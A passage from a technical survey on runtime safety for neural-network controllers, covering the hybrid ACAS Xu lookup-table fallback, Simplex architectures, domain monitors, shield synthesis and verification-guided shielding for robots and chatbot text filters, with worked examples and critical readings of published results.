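If repairing a model would make it too inaccurate and the hazard analysis rules out loosening the requirement, engineers can keep the model as it is, work out where it fails, and switch for those inputs to a fallback, a separate component they trust. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from design studies, which can show that a system would be safe under stated assumptions but rarely include data from systems in use.

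*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes the most complete published example, a hybrid design for ACAS Xu.

### A network with part of its lookup table

The ACAS Xu networks are meant to replace a lookup table that Damour and colleagues say takes up 4 gigabytes. Because the table is part of the standard that authorities have already accepted, Damour and colleagues require the system to give the same advisory as the table. This requirement covers far more situations than the ten properties from 2017.

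The table lists scores only at the points of a grid. Neighbouring grid points form the corners of boxes that fill the input space. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is one the table can give there. If all corners give "strong left", the network must give "strong left" throughout the box, but if some corners give "weak left" instead, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. The table gives a single advisory in 87% of the boxes.

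Engineers check the boxes before the system is installed. They first run DeepPoly, a fast bound method, and then use the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes it leaves undecided. They store the boxes that fail, together with their part of the table, in a "safety net". In flight, a check module tests whether each input lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

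Damour and colleagues reduced the full problem from 36.8 million boxes to 304,000 by fixing the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. They also considered only horizontal advice, with no time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, since slower aircraft get similar advice. Fixing the speeds is a reasonable way to make the study manageable, but the results don't prove anything about other speeds.

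They tested the 2017 network and two new ones that they had trained on the whole table. Overfitting, normally a fault, was desirable here because the table contains every case the network has to reproduce.

| | 2017 network | New networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pass | 14 minutes | 15 and 16 minutes |
| Exact pass | 63 hours | 48 and 56 hours |
| Storage for failed boxes | 974 kB | 4.1 and 4.0 kB |

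The limits of one box take up 24 bytes, so 974 kB corresponds to about 40,600 failed boxes (13% of the total) and 4.1 kB to about 170. Other publications give less favourable figures. Christensen and colleagues cite 162 and 39 kB for the new networks. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from the Toulouse AI research institute ANITI, reports that the best of four networks passed 94% of the 304,000 boxes. The limits of the remaining 18,000 or so would still take up less than half a megabyte.

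The results are less encouraging for the full problem, in which both speeds vary. Verifying one of ANITI's networks took 29 days, and 93.4% of the boxes passed. Storing just the limits of the other 2.4 million boxes, at 40 bytes each, would take 97 megabytes. Katz and colleagues report that the original networks take up less than 3 megabytes, so the fallback would use most of the memory, though the total would still be far below 4 gigabytes.

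### What it means to agree with the table

Where a box's corners give different advisories, the network can pass the box test and still switch between them in a different place from the table. The table's behaviour between grid points also depends on the implementation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rounds each input to the nearest grid point, but according to Christensen and colleagues, the original implementations interpolated the scores.

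This can matter. Suppose that two neighbouring grid points have the following scores, and the lowest score wins.

| | Strong left | Strong right | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Point B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Halfway, interpolated | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Halfway between the points, interpolation gives "clear of conflict", which neither point gives. If the other corners of the box resemble these two, a network that also gives "clear of conflict" there would fail the box test, while one that gives "strong right" would pass.

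Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding. They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, small open-source systems modelled on ACAS X that give horizontal and vertical advice respectively. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored a correction for each wrong answer. In flight, the program rounds the input to the nearest grid point before running the network or looking up a correction. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed rounding inputs so that engineers could check a network by running it on every possible rounded input.

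This doesn't require a verifier, and the result is exact on the grid, but the grid can be coarse. HCAS uses 41 values for the angle to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the recorded position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by up to 785 feet sideways.

A faithful copy also reproduces the table's faults. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten ACAS Xu properties on the tables and found that four fail after some previous advisories. These failures are less alarming than they sound. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the method stores only the selected advisory, so it can't have checked them in their original form. Properties 5 and 7 fail only after previous advisories that Katz and colleagues' versions don't cover. The table satisfies property 8, which one of the networks violates, so a safety net would correct a real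 error there.

However, a network that differs from the table is not necessarily less safe. In Julian's simulations, the single large network led to fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, and Irfan and colleagues could guarantee a larger separation for their networks than for their table. The hybrid design loses any such advantage but keeps behaviour that authorities have already accepted.

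### Is the network still worth having?

With enough corrections, any network becomes correct on the grid. Even a network that always outputs "clear of conflict" would work if the safety net stored every state where the lookup table's advisory is a turn. The network's accuracy therefore affects only how much memory the system needs. The table below compares the sizes that Christensen and colleagues report with the size of a plain list that uses one byte to store the correct advisory at each grid point.

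| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list, no network | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report that memory use falls by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they compare both with a 4 GiB table for ACAS X, a much larger system. Neither safety net uses less memory than a plain list of its own system's advisories. The researchers estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but the list could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because four bits are enough to encode nine advisories. A network might still save memory at full scale, where they estimate that a single part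 of ACAS Xu has 1.2 billion states.

Boniol and colleagues found another way to shrink the real tables. A binary decision diagram replaces a table with a series of yes-or-no tests and merges identical parts. For example, the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)" takes eight rows as a table but only three tests as a diagram. If y is false, the result is false. If y is true, the result is true when x is true and otherwise equals z. Large regions of the ACAS Xu table have the same advisory, so merging makes it much smaller.

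Each of the five 944-megabyte tables became a diagram of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, with the same advisory at every grid point. Boniol and colleagues say a network with a safety net needs at least 65 megabytes per table. The diagram was also faster, averaging 0.45 microseconds per answer on a desktop computer, compared with 1.6 for the network.

They also measured how often five of the 2017 networks match the tables. The networks agreed in 92 to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. Some of this gap may come from a change in the tables. The networks were trained on an early prototype of the tables with nine values for the time until vertical separation is lost, while the tables in the test have ten.

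The diagrams leave out the scores, which is a serious limitation because, when there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for all of them before it chooses an advisory. The networks of Christensen and colleagues also learn only the winning advisory, and Damour and colleagues check only the winner. So none of the three designs guarantees the right advice when there is more than one intruder.

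### The Simplex architecture

Most models have no table to fall back on. The general approach for them is runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates and stepping in before it becomes unsafe. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method for linear programs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

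The backup doesn't have to do the main controller's job. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it can be much simpler. A delivery robot's backup may do nothing but stop. (A shield, by contrast, can correct a single action and leave the main controller in charge.)

In a purely digital system, a monitor can check each result and block a bad one. A moving car can't stop instantly, so the monitor has to act while the backup can still help. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the system stays within its safety limits forever after the backup takes over in that state. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the set of these states the "recovery region". This region is smaller than the set of currently safe states, because a car one metre from a wall hasn't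 crashed but may be unable to avoid it.

The cruise control from the previous section shows how early the switch must come. Its car needs 10 metres if it brakes at once, but 25.4 metres if it first accelerates for a second. Because the monitor runs only once a second, it must switch to the fallback whenever the gap is below 25.4 metres. If the brakes take another half-second to respond and the car keeps accelerating during that delay, the threshold rises to 34.2 metres.

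Engineers have to prove three things about any such design. The table lists them for the cruise control and the hybrid ACAS Xu system.

| To be proved | Cruise control | Hybrid ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises the region | The real gap is never smaller than the monitor assumes | The safety net contains every box that failed |
| The switch comes in time | Braking still works after the worst acceleration and every delay | The check finishes before the system issues an advisory |
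| The fallback is safe from that state | The brakes are as strong as assumed, and the car ahead moves as assumed | The table's own advice is safe |

The fallback in ACAS Xu has an easier task than a cruise control's brakes in one respect. The brakes may have to get the car out of a dangerous situation that the network created. ACAS Xu is meant to follow the table from the start of an encounter, so the table never has to do this for the aircraft.

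A proof about the backup also doesn't help if the backup fails to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects against faults in the main controller, but not against a crash of the operating system that the main controller, monitor and backup share.

#### How much freedom the main controller keeps

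A cautious proof about the backup restricts when the main controller can operate. Suppose engineers can prove only that the brakes reach 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, perhaps because the road may be wet. The limit then rises from 25.4 to 29 metres, and the backup takes over in many situations that the main controller could have handled.

One remedy is to have several backups. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mobile robots that follow a path. Each backup has a certified region from which it can bring the robot back to its path. As the robot moves, the system computes which region applies in the current conditions and can switch safely between backups. This gives the main controller more room to operate. In tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers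 introduced faults, and when they used a main controller trained by imitation.

#### A backup without a proof

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup does not have to be verified in advance if the system checks the backup's plans while running. At each step, a program predicts what would happen if the system carried out the main controller's next command and then followed the backup's plan. If every predicted state is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, it follows the plan it stored one step earlier, which has already passed the check.

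For example, accelerating and then braking would take 25.4 metres. If the gap is only 20 metres, the program rejects the command and the car brakes according to the stored plan. This works as long as the first plan was safe and every plan ends in a state where the system can stay safe.

The backup can then even be another neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands. The safety proof instead depends on the prediction, which has to cover everything the other aircraft might do. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) takes a similar approach to neural safety certificates, checking their conditions while the system runs instead of proving them for all states beforehand.

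### Domain monitors, output limits and voting

Many systems use simpler checks, such as a domain monitor, which switches to the fallback if the model's input lies outside the region where engineers trust the model. In the pipe example, the two-neuron network keeps the pressure at or below 1.5 whenever x₂ is at most 0.75, so the monitor only has to check x₂ against that limit. If the monitor gets the same reading as the network, it needs no margin for sensor error, because the proof applies to the reading the network receives, whether or not it is accurate. The cruise-control monitor does need a margin, because a collision depends on the real gap and not on the measured one.

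For a network with few inputs, the certified region can be a list of boxes, as in the ACAS Xu design. Nobody can write such a list for camera images, so engineers often use a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, those that look unlike the training data. ANITI's researchers argue that detecting these inputs is the wrong goal, because a network can be right about an unusual picture and wrong about an ordinary one. They found that the best detector of unusual inputs is not always the best at catching errors, and they propose judging monitors by whether they reject the inputs the network gets wrong.

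Even with a good monitor, engineers must trade false alarms against missed errors. Suppose a network gets 1% of images wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of these errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers. Out of 10,000 images, it catches 90 errors, misses 10, and raises 495 false alarms, so about 85% of the switches to the fallback are unnecessary. Engineers can reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors.

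An output limit restricts the answer regardless of the input. A valve that never opens beyond a pressure of 1.5 protects the pipe whatever the network does, and engineers can test the valve without knowing anything about the network. Limits can also come from physics. An aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second and can slow down by at most 4 metres per second squared needs at least 612 metres to stop, so a system can reject any shorter estimate. But an output limit catches only answers that are impossible or never acceptable. It can't catch a "strong left" that should have been "strong right", because both are normal advisories.

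With a camera, a system can also compare successive frames and act only on what most of them show. If a network misses a vehicle in 10% of frames and the errors are independent, it will miss the vehicle in at least two out of three frames only 2.8% of the time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Local robustness makes this worse, because a network that is robust around a frame it gets wrong will make the same mistake on the next frame if that frame lies within the proved distance. Voting across frames helps with brief disturbances such as a flicker, but not with fog or an unfamiliar type of vehicle, and waiting for more frames delays the response.

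More elaborate systems track an object's position over time. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report with the company Daedalean on detecting other aircraft in camera images, covers both this tracking and monitors for unusual inputs. A tracker can keep following an aircraft through a few frames in which the network misses it, but only if the network has already detected the aircraft.

### Why perception is harder

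All three proofs become difficult when the model interprets images. There is no table of correct answers that could be used to find the failing region in advance. While the system runs, a monitor would have to recognise vehicles better than the network does to reliably detect when the network has missed one.

A system may have a safe action available even when it has no perception component it can trust. An aircraft can often abandon its approach, and a car can stop. But something has to trigger that action, and if the network wrongly reports an empty runway, nothing triggers the aircraft to abandon its landing. Always taking the cautious action would avoid this problem but make the system useless. Some tasks may have no safe action at all. ANITI studies a drone that has to find an emergency landing site in a city. If it finds none, it aborts the flight, which may endanger the people below.

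The main alternative is a second source of information that fails for different reasons. A second copy of the same network adds nothing because it makes the same mistakes, and networks trained on similar data may share many mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes these shared faults as common in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. Its design, like that of its predecessor Perception Simplex, applies the Simplex pattern to perception, so a simpler safety component can take over part of the task. For instance, a check for any solid object in the car's path doesn't have to decide whether the object is a person or a vehicle.

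*Synergistic Simplex* also lets the learned and safety components share information, which can help avoid unnecessary fallbacks. This makes the proof harder, because engineers must show that a wrong message from the learned component can't weaken the safety component. A safety component can guarantee detection only of objects its sensor can register, so both components may still miss a small or distant obstacle.

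## Experiments with runtime shields

A shield checks every action a model proposes and replaces any that would break the requirement. Researchers have tested shields mostly in simulation, on controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

### From a requirement to a shield

Engineers start by writing the requirement in temporal logic. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give the example of a robot that must not turn left twice in a row:

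always (left → not left at the next step)

If the robot has just turned left and its controller proposes another left turn, the shield substitutes a different action, such as a right turn. The shield doesn't need the controller's weights, so it works with any controller for that robot.

Earlier shields of this kind could handle only yes-or-no statements. The method of Rodríguez and colleagues also accepts numbers. In their main example, a controller reads a whole number x, outputs a whole number y, and must always obey two rules:

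x < 10 → y > 9 at the next step

x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x

| Step | x | Proposed y | Permitted y | y after the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | at most 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | at most 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | any | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | at least 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | exactly 10 | 10 |

To build the shield, a program replaces each comparison, such as x < 10, with a yes-or-no variable. It adds a formula that rules out impossible combinations (x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x can't all be true at once). Existing tools can then solve the resulting yes-or-no problem.

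#### Looking further ahead

A shield must check more than the next step if an action can make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at up to 3 metres per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves at the new speed. If it is 2 metres from the wall at speed 3, it can slow only to 2, which takes it right up to the wall. On the next step it can slow only to 1, so it crashes.

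A program can find all such hopeless states by working backwards, as Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with the crashes and adds every state in which no available action is sure to avoid the states already listed. It repeats this until no states are left to add. For the robot, the first round adds speeds 2 and 3 at the wall and speed 3 at 1 metre. The second round adds speed 3 at 2 metres, and the third adds nothing.

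The remaining states form the "winning region". From each of them, at least one action keeps the robot inside the region, and the shield permits all such actions and no others. If the robot is 4 metres from the wall at speed 2, accelerating to speed 3 would leave it 1 metre away. It wouldn't have crashed yet, but it would be outside the winning region, so if the controller selects that action, the shield could hold the robot's speed at 2 instead.

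The term comes from game theory. If other vehicles or gusts of wind affect the outcome, the program treats them as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. If the opponent can always win, no shield exists. This happened with the mine pump once high water and methane could occur together, until a program weakened the pump's requirement.

If a shield exists and the system starts in the winning region, the system never breaks the requirement, however long it runs and however bad its controller is. This is guaranteed only if the model of the world and the readings the shield receives are correct.

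#### Shields that allow some risk

A drone can't rule out every gust of wind, so some shields permit an action if it keeps the risk of an accident below a limit. Koenighofer and colleagues point out a weakness in the usual way of calculating this risk. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and one action carries a 6% risk while another carries none. At every step, the shield calculates the risk as if the controller will choose the harmless action from then on, so it permits the risky action each time. A controller that takes the risky action four times in a row has a 22% chance of an accident. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares several shield constructions by whether they keep the risk within the limit and how many actions they permit.

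### Networks with a clean test record

In 2024, Corsi and colleagues tested verification combined with shielding on two simulated navigation tasks, Particle World and Mapless Navigation. In Mapless Navigation, a robot has to reach a target without a map. They trained more than 250 networks per task and examined the five best, which had no collisions in 100 trials. Verification still found unsafe inputs for all five.

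A hundred trials without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they show with 95% confidence only that a network collides in fewer than about 3% of trials. Picking the best of 250 networks weakens the evidence further. If every network collided in 2% of trials, about 33 of the 250 would complete 100 trials without a collision by chance.

A verifier can also find unsafe inputs that never occur in use, so a failed verification alone doesn't predict a crash. But Corsi and colleagues recorded collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62% for networks without a shield. If these are rates per trial, such a network has a 54 to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the test record is compatible with the failed verification.

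A shield that checked every action stopped every collision, and it changed only about 5 to 11% of the actions. It made decisions 31 to 40 times slower in Particle World and about 4.5 times slower in Mapless Navigation. The slowdown also depends on the network, because the same shield adds proportionally less time when the network itself is slow.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

Corsi and colleagues reduced this cost by verifying the network first. Their method has five steps:

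1. Split the input domain into boxes and use ε-ProVe, the sampling method, to list those that look safe.
2. Check these boxes with an exact verifier, and treat any that fail as unsafe.
3. Group the unsafe boxes into clusters.
4. Encode the clusters as a compact formula that a program can evaluate quickly.
5. While the system runs, test whether the current input lies in a cluster, and run the shield only if it does.

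The two-neuron network and its requirement y ≤ 1.5 illustrate the clustering. After four rounds of halving, the verifier has still not proved eight boxes safe. These boxes cover 10.2% of the square and fit into one larger box, where x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.75. The larger box covers 12.5% of the square, so the shield runs slightly more often than necessary, but the program needs only two comparisons to decide whether to run it. Making a cluster too large never endangers safety, but leaving out part of a box not proved safe could.

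Switching the shield off where the verifier has proved that every output satisfies the requirement doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the shield would have let all of those outputs through. This argument works directly for rules about single outputs. A rule such as "no two left turns in a row" also depends on the previous action, so either that action must be one of the verified inputs, or the shield has to stay on wherever the network might turn left.

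#### How much time this saves

Corsi and colleagues report a significant reduction in overhead. The reduction depends on how often the robot enters a cluster. If the shield makes a decision 40 times slower, the average decision takes 1.4 times as long as it would without a shield when the robot spends 1% of its steps in clusters, 4.9 times as long at 10%, and more than 20 times as long at 50%. The test in step 5 adds further time in each case.

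Some overhead would remain even with perfect clusters. If the shield ran only on the 5 to 11% of steps where it changes the action, the average decision would take 2.5 to 5.3 times as long as with the network alone, based on the slowdowns measured in Particle World.

The slowest decision doesn't get faster either, because the robot still has to wait for the shield inside a cluster. If a controller must respond within a fixed time, its processor must be able to run the shield within that time, even if the robot rarely needs the shield. A lower average decision time mainly saves energy and leaves the processor free for other work.

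#### How well it scales

The exact check in step 2 was feasible in Particle World, but Corsi and colleagues skipped it in Mapless Navigation, so the guarantee for that task is only statistical. The timings also leave out the symbolic encoding in step 4, which engineers do once before installing the system but must repeat whenever they retrain the network.

The first two steps quickly get harder as the number of inputs grows. Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes if there are two inputs and 1,024 if there are ten. A second round of halving turns the 1,024 into more than a million. Checks made while the system runs, like those in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, avoid this preparation but must finish within the time available for each decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) applies verification-guided shielding to one module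 of a much larger system.

The shield can also become too large. Koenighofer and colleagues say that current methods handle models of the world with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. A grid with 100 values for each of four quantities has 100 million states, and a grid with six quantities has a trillion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the model into parts and computes their shields in parallel. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that compresses a finished shield to fit on a small embedded device.

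### Obstacles that appear on the way

An ordinary shield is built for one fixed requirement, but in unfamiliar surroundings a robot's safety requirement depends on obstacles whose locations aren't known in advance. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, tested a shield for a simulated robot that senses only a small square around itself. Any combination of cells in this square might be blocked. With 100 cells, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to build a separate shield for each in advance.

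The researchers instead prepared one shield per cell and combined them as the robot drove. The combined shield permits only actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave a state with no permitted action. Between two obstacles, for example, one shield may permit only a left move and the other only a right move. The program then removes that state, along with every action that could lead to it, and repeats this until each remaining state has a permitted action.

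The robot can't see beyond the square, so the shield treats the edge as a wall. When a new obstacle comes into view, there may be no valid new shield for the robot's current position. The robot then continues with the old shield, which still keeps it inside the area it had already seen. The proof assumes obstacles don't move, so it doesn't cover pedestrians.

The simulated robot never collided with anything, which the researchers call unsurprising because the shield is correct by construction. Preparing the single shields took a few minutes. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. However, the simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A simulation can pause until the shield is ready, but a real robot would keep moving.

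#### Shielding compared with repair

When a new obstacle will stay in place, engineers can also repair the controller. Lv and colleagues compared shielding with their method for repairing a controller and its safety certificate, with 200 runs per setting. The table gives the results for one of the hardest settings.

| | Repair | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 100% | 97% |
| Average reward | 54.59 | 51.30 |
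| Total time | 95.7 s | 573.2 s |

The time for the repair method includes the repair itself. The shield took six times as long because it repeats its checks in every run, and across all settings it intervened between 241 and 1,354 times. The repair is done only once, so 200 runs are more than enough to make up the time it takes. The shield might be faster for an obstacle that the system meets only once or twice. The shield's 97% success rate means that six of the 200 runs failed. If any of these were collisions, that shield did not provide the guarantee that a correctly computed winning region gives.

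### When the model of the world is wrong

A simulation that uses the same equations as the shield can expose programming errors but not errors in the equations. Georgescu and colleagues tested the second kind of error by training controllers under one set of assumptions and then changing the conditions. In the mine, high water and methane never occurred together during training, but later they did. The table compares a fixed shield, which lets actions through when its two rules conflict, with the adaptive shield, which rewrites its rules. Success means meeting the weakened requirement.

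| | Success in training | Success after the change | Actions replaced after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | 19% |

The fixed shield replaced twice as many actions as the adaptive one and still failed, so frequent intervention does not show that a shield is working.

Georgescu and colleagues found the same problem in *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The fixed shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step. It protected the submarine throughout training but failed when oxygen began to fall twice as fast below a certain level. By the time the shield would have sent the submarine to the surface, too little oxygen remained for the trip.

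One response is to use the shield only while the world behaves as its model predicts. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for a simulated car. The simulator and the shield's model differed so much that the shield would have been off in most situations. The researchers therefore checked only whether the car was in a state that the safety proof covers. This kept the shield on, but the proof still assumes that the car moves as the model predicts.

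A shield can also fail when its model is correct but its sensor readings are wrong. Suppose the robot from the earlier example is 3 metres from the wall at speed 2, but its sensor reports 6 metres. The shield lets it accelerate to 3 because, according to the sensor, it would then have 3 metres left, just enough to stop. Instead, the robot hits the wall at speed 3. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Engineers can write a collision-avoidance requirement in terms of distances and speeds, but the shield relies on other components to measure them.

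### Safe actions and finished tasks

A replacement action can satisfy the requirement and still stop the system from doing its job, as when a robot avoids hitting walls by never moving. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that blocking actions is enough to prevent an accident, but generally not enough to make a drone reach its destination. A shield can stop the drone from draining the battery it needs to get there. Deciding when to force the drone towards its destination is harder, since it might have gone there anyway.

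Their own simulations show how the permitted risk affects the task. A drone had to deliver a package past some buildings, and the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of a crash. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps sent it around a building, which lowered its reward. With a risk limit of 3 or 5%, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. It learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield or the strictest one.

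In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) used a shield to keep controllers safe in a navigation task and a particle simulation without lowering their success rate. The shield adjusts continuous actions, such as speeds, so it can often make a small correction where a shield limited to a short list of actions would have to choose a very different one.

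## Models too large to verify whole

Most of the shielded controllers were small networks that read a few sensors. Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These models build on large language models, and nobody can verify either kind as a whole.

One reason large language models can't be verified whole is their size. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet-16, the largest network in the verification competition. Another reason is their attention layers, whose outputs verifiers can only bound. Tumlin and colleagues don't include attention layers in their list of the layers NNV supports.

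Text is another difficulty, because a language model processes it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A requirement can cover a range of brightness values for a pixel, but there is nothing halfway between the words "take" and "avoid". The model can also give many different replies to the same prompt, because it computes a probability for every possible next token, usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible replies of 32 tokens.

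The hardest part is specifying the requirement, and a faster verifier would not solve this problem. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure. Information about a dose may help a nurse and harm another reader, so a property that rules out harmful advice would have to describe the reader as well as the text.

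Researchers therefore prove something narrower, about a small part of the system, a small model or a requirement that a program can check.

### Moving the requirement into a small network

FEARL, the robot design in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, splits the controller in two. A large model turns the image and the instruction into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons then uses this vector and readings from safety sensors to choose the action. A function at the end of the large model keeps every number in the context vector between −1 and 1, so all inputs to the small network have known limits.

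The properties then have the form

for all s in R and all z in [−1, 1]ᵈ, the network does not choose an unsafe action,

where s stands for the sensor readings, R for a set of dangerous readings and z for the context vector with its d numbers. For example, an indoor robot measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions with a laser scanner. If the three leftmost distances are all 20 centimetres or less, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. Because the property covers every possible z, it holds even if the large model misreads the image or the instruction.

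An extended version of the sampling method ε-ProVe finds the certified region. For the remaining inputs, a shield replaces any action that breaks a rule. The simulated tests covered four controllers, including one built on SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield |
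|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the shield, no violations occurred in any task. The researchers describe the loss in performance as small, which is true of three controllers, but SmolVLA's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. SmolVLA's certified region was larger than the custom model's, yet the shield replaced its actions nine times as often. This can happen because the certified share measures volume, and a robot may spend much of its time in the uncertified part.

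The researchers also proved an upper limit on the loss. It is the product of the number of steps, the uncertified share of the inputs, the highest possible reward, and a factor of at least 1 for how unevenly the robot visits its input space. For the custom indoor model, with up to 500 steps and 21.1% of the inputs uncertified, the limit is at least 105 times the highest possible reward. It exceeds the highest possible reward in the other three tasks too, so only the measured losses are informative.

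The safety guarantee is statistical. The researchers set ε-ProVe so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The shield is off in that region, so nothing would stop an unsafe action there. The small network has 64 hidden neurons, so an exact verifier might be able to check the boxes that ε-ProVe proposes, as Marabou did in the Particle World experiment.

#### A test on a real robot

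The researchers also ran a version of the indoor controller on a real robot, without retraining it. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never hit anything. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. The shield helped, although 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

The certificate was weaker here because the researchers cut the number of samples per box from 3,500 to 100 to save time. They report 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That is hard to reconcile with the sample size, since a box in which 0.5% of inputs are unsafe would pass a test of 100 random samples about 61% of the time.

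Safety also depends on the sensors. If the scanner returns no valid reading in some direction, the program assumes the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a missing reading counts as free space. Each of the five indoor rules applies only if at least two neighbouring readings are short. At a distance of 20 centimetres, neighbouring laser beams are about 6 centimetres apart, so a thin table leg may shorten only one reading and trigger none of the rules. A proof about the small network can't reveal either problem.

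The design works for requirements that engineers can write in terms of distances and positions. The researchers say they can't yet handle, for example, the requirement that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table. The large model has to recognise the glass, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

### Filters for text

A small component of a chatbot can also enforce a requirement. Some proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. A filter could detect such questions and trigger a fixed reply, so that disclosure does not depend on the language model. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied filters for this purpose and for detecting medical questions. Their filters have one hidden layer of 128 neurons, like the networks in the competition's safeNLP benchmark.

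A filter of this kind labels a sentence using only its embedding, a list of numbers (30 in this study) that should be similar for sentences with similar meanings. A separate, unverified model produces the embedding. The verifier takes a box of embeddings and tries to prove that the filter gives every point in it the same label.

A proof about a box is therefore a statement about lists of numbers. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence, and nobody can turn a point back into text to see what it would mean. Casadio and colleagues measured how much language the boxes contain by generating variants of the original sentences, such as ones with typing errors or changed words, and counting how many fell inside a box.

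| Boxes | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| ±0.05 around each sentence | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Around each sentence and its rewordings | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

The first row comes from ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, and the other two from Marabou. The smallest boxes were easy to verify but nearly useless. For medical questions, they contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. Boxes drawn around a sentence and several rewordings did better on both measures. Training the filter on such boxes allowed more proofs without reducing the number of variants they contained.

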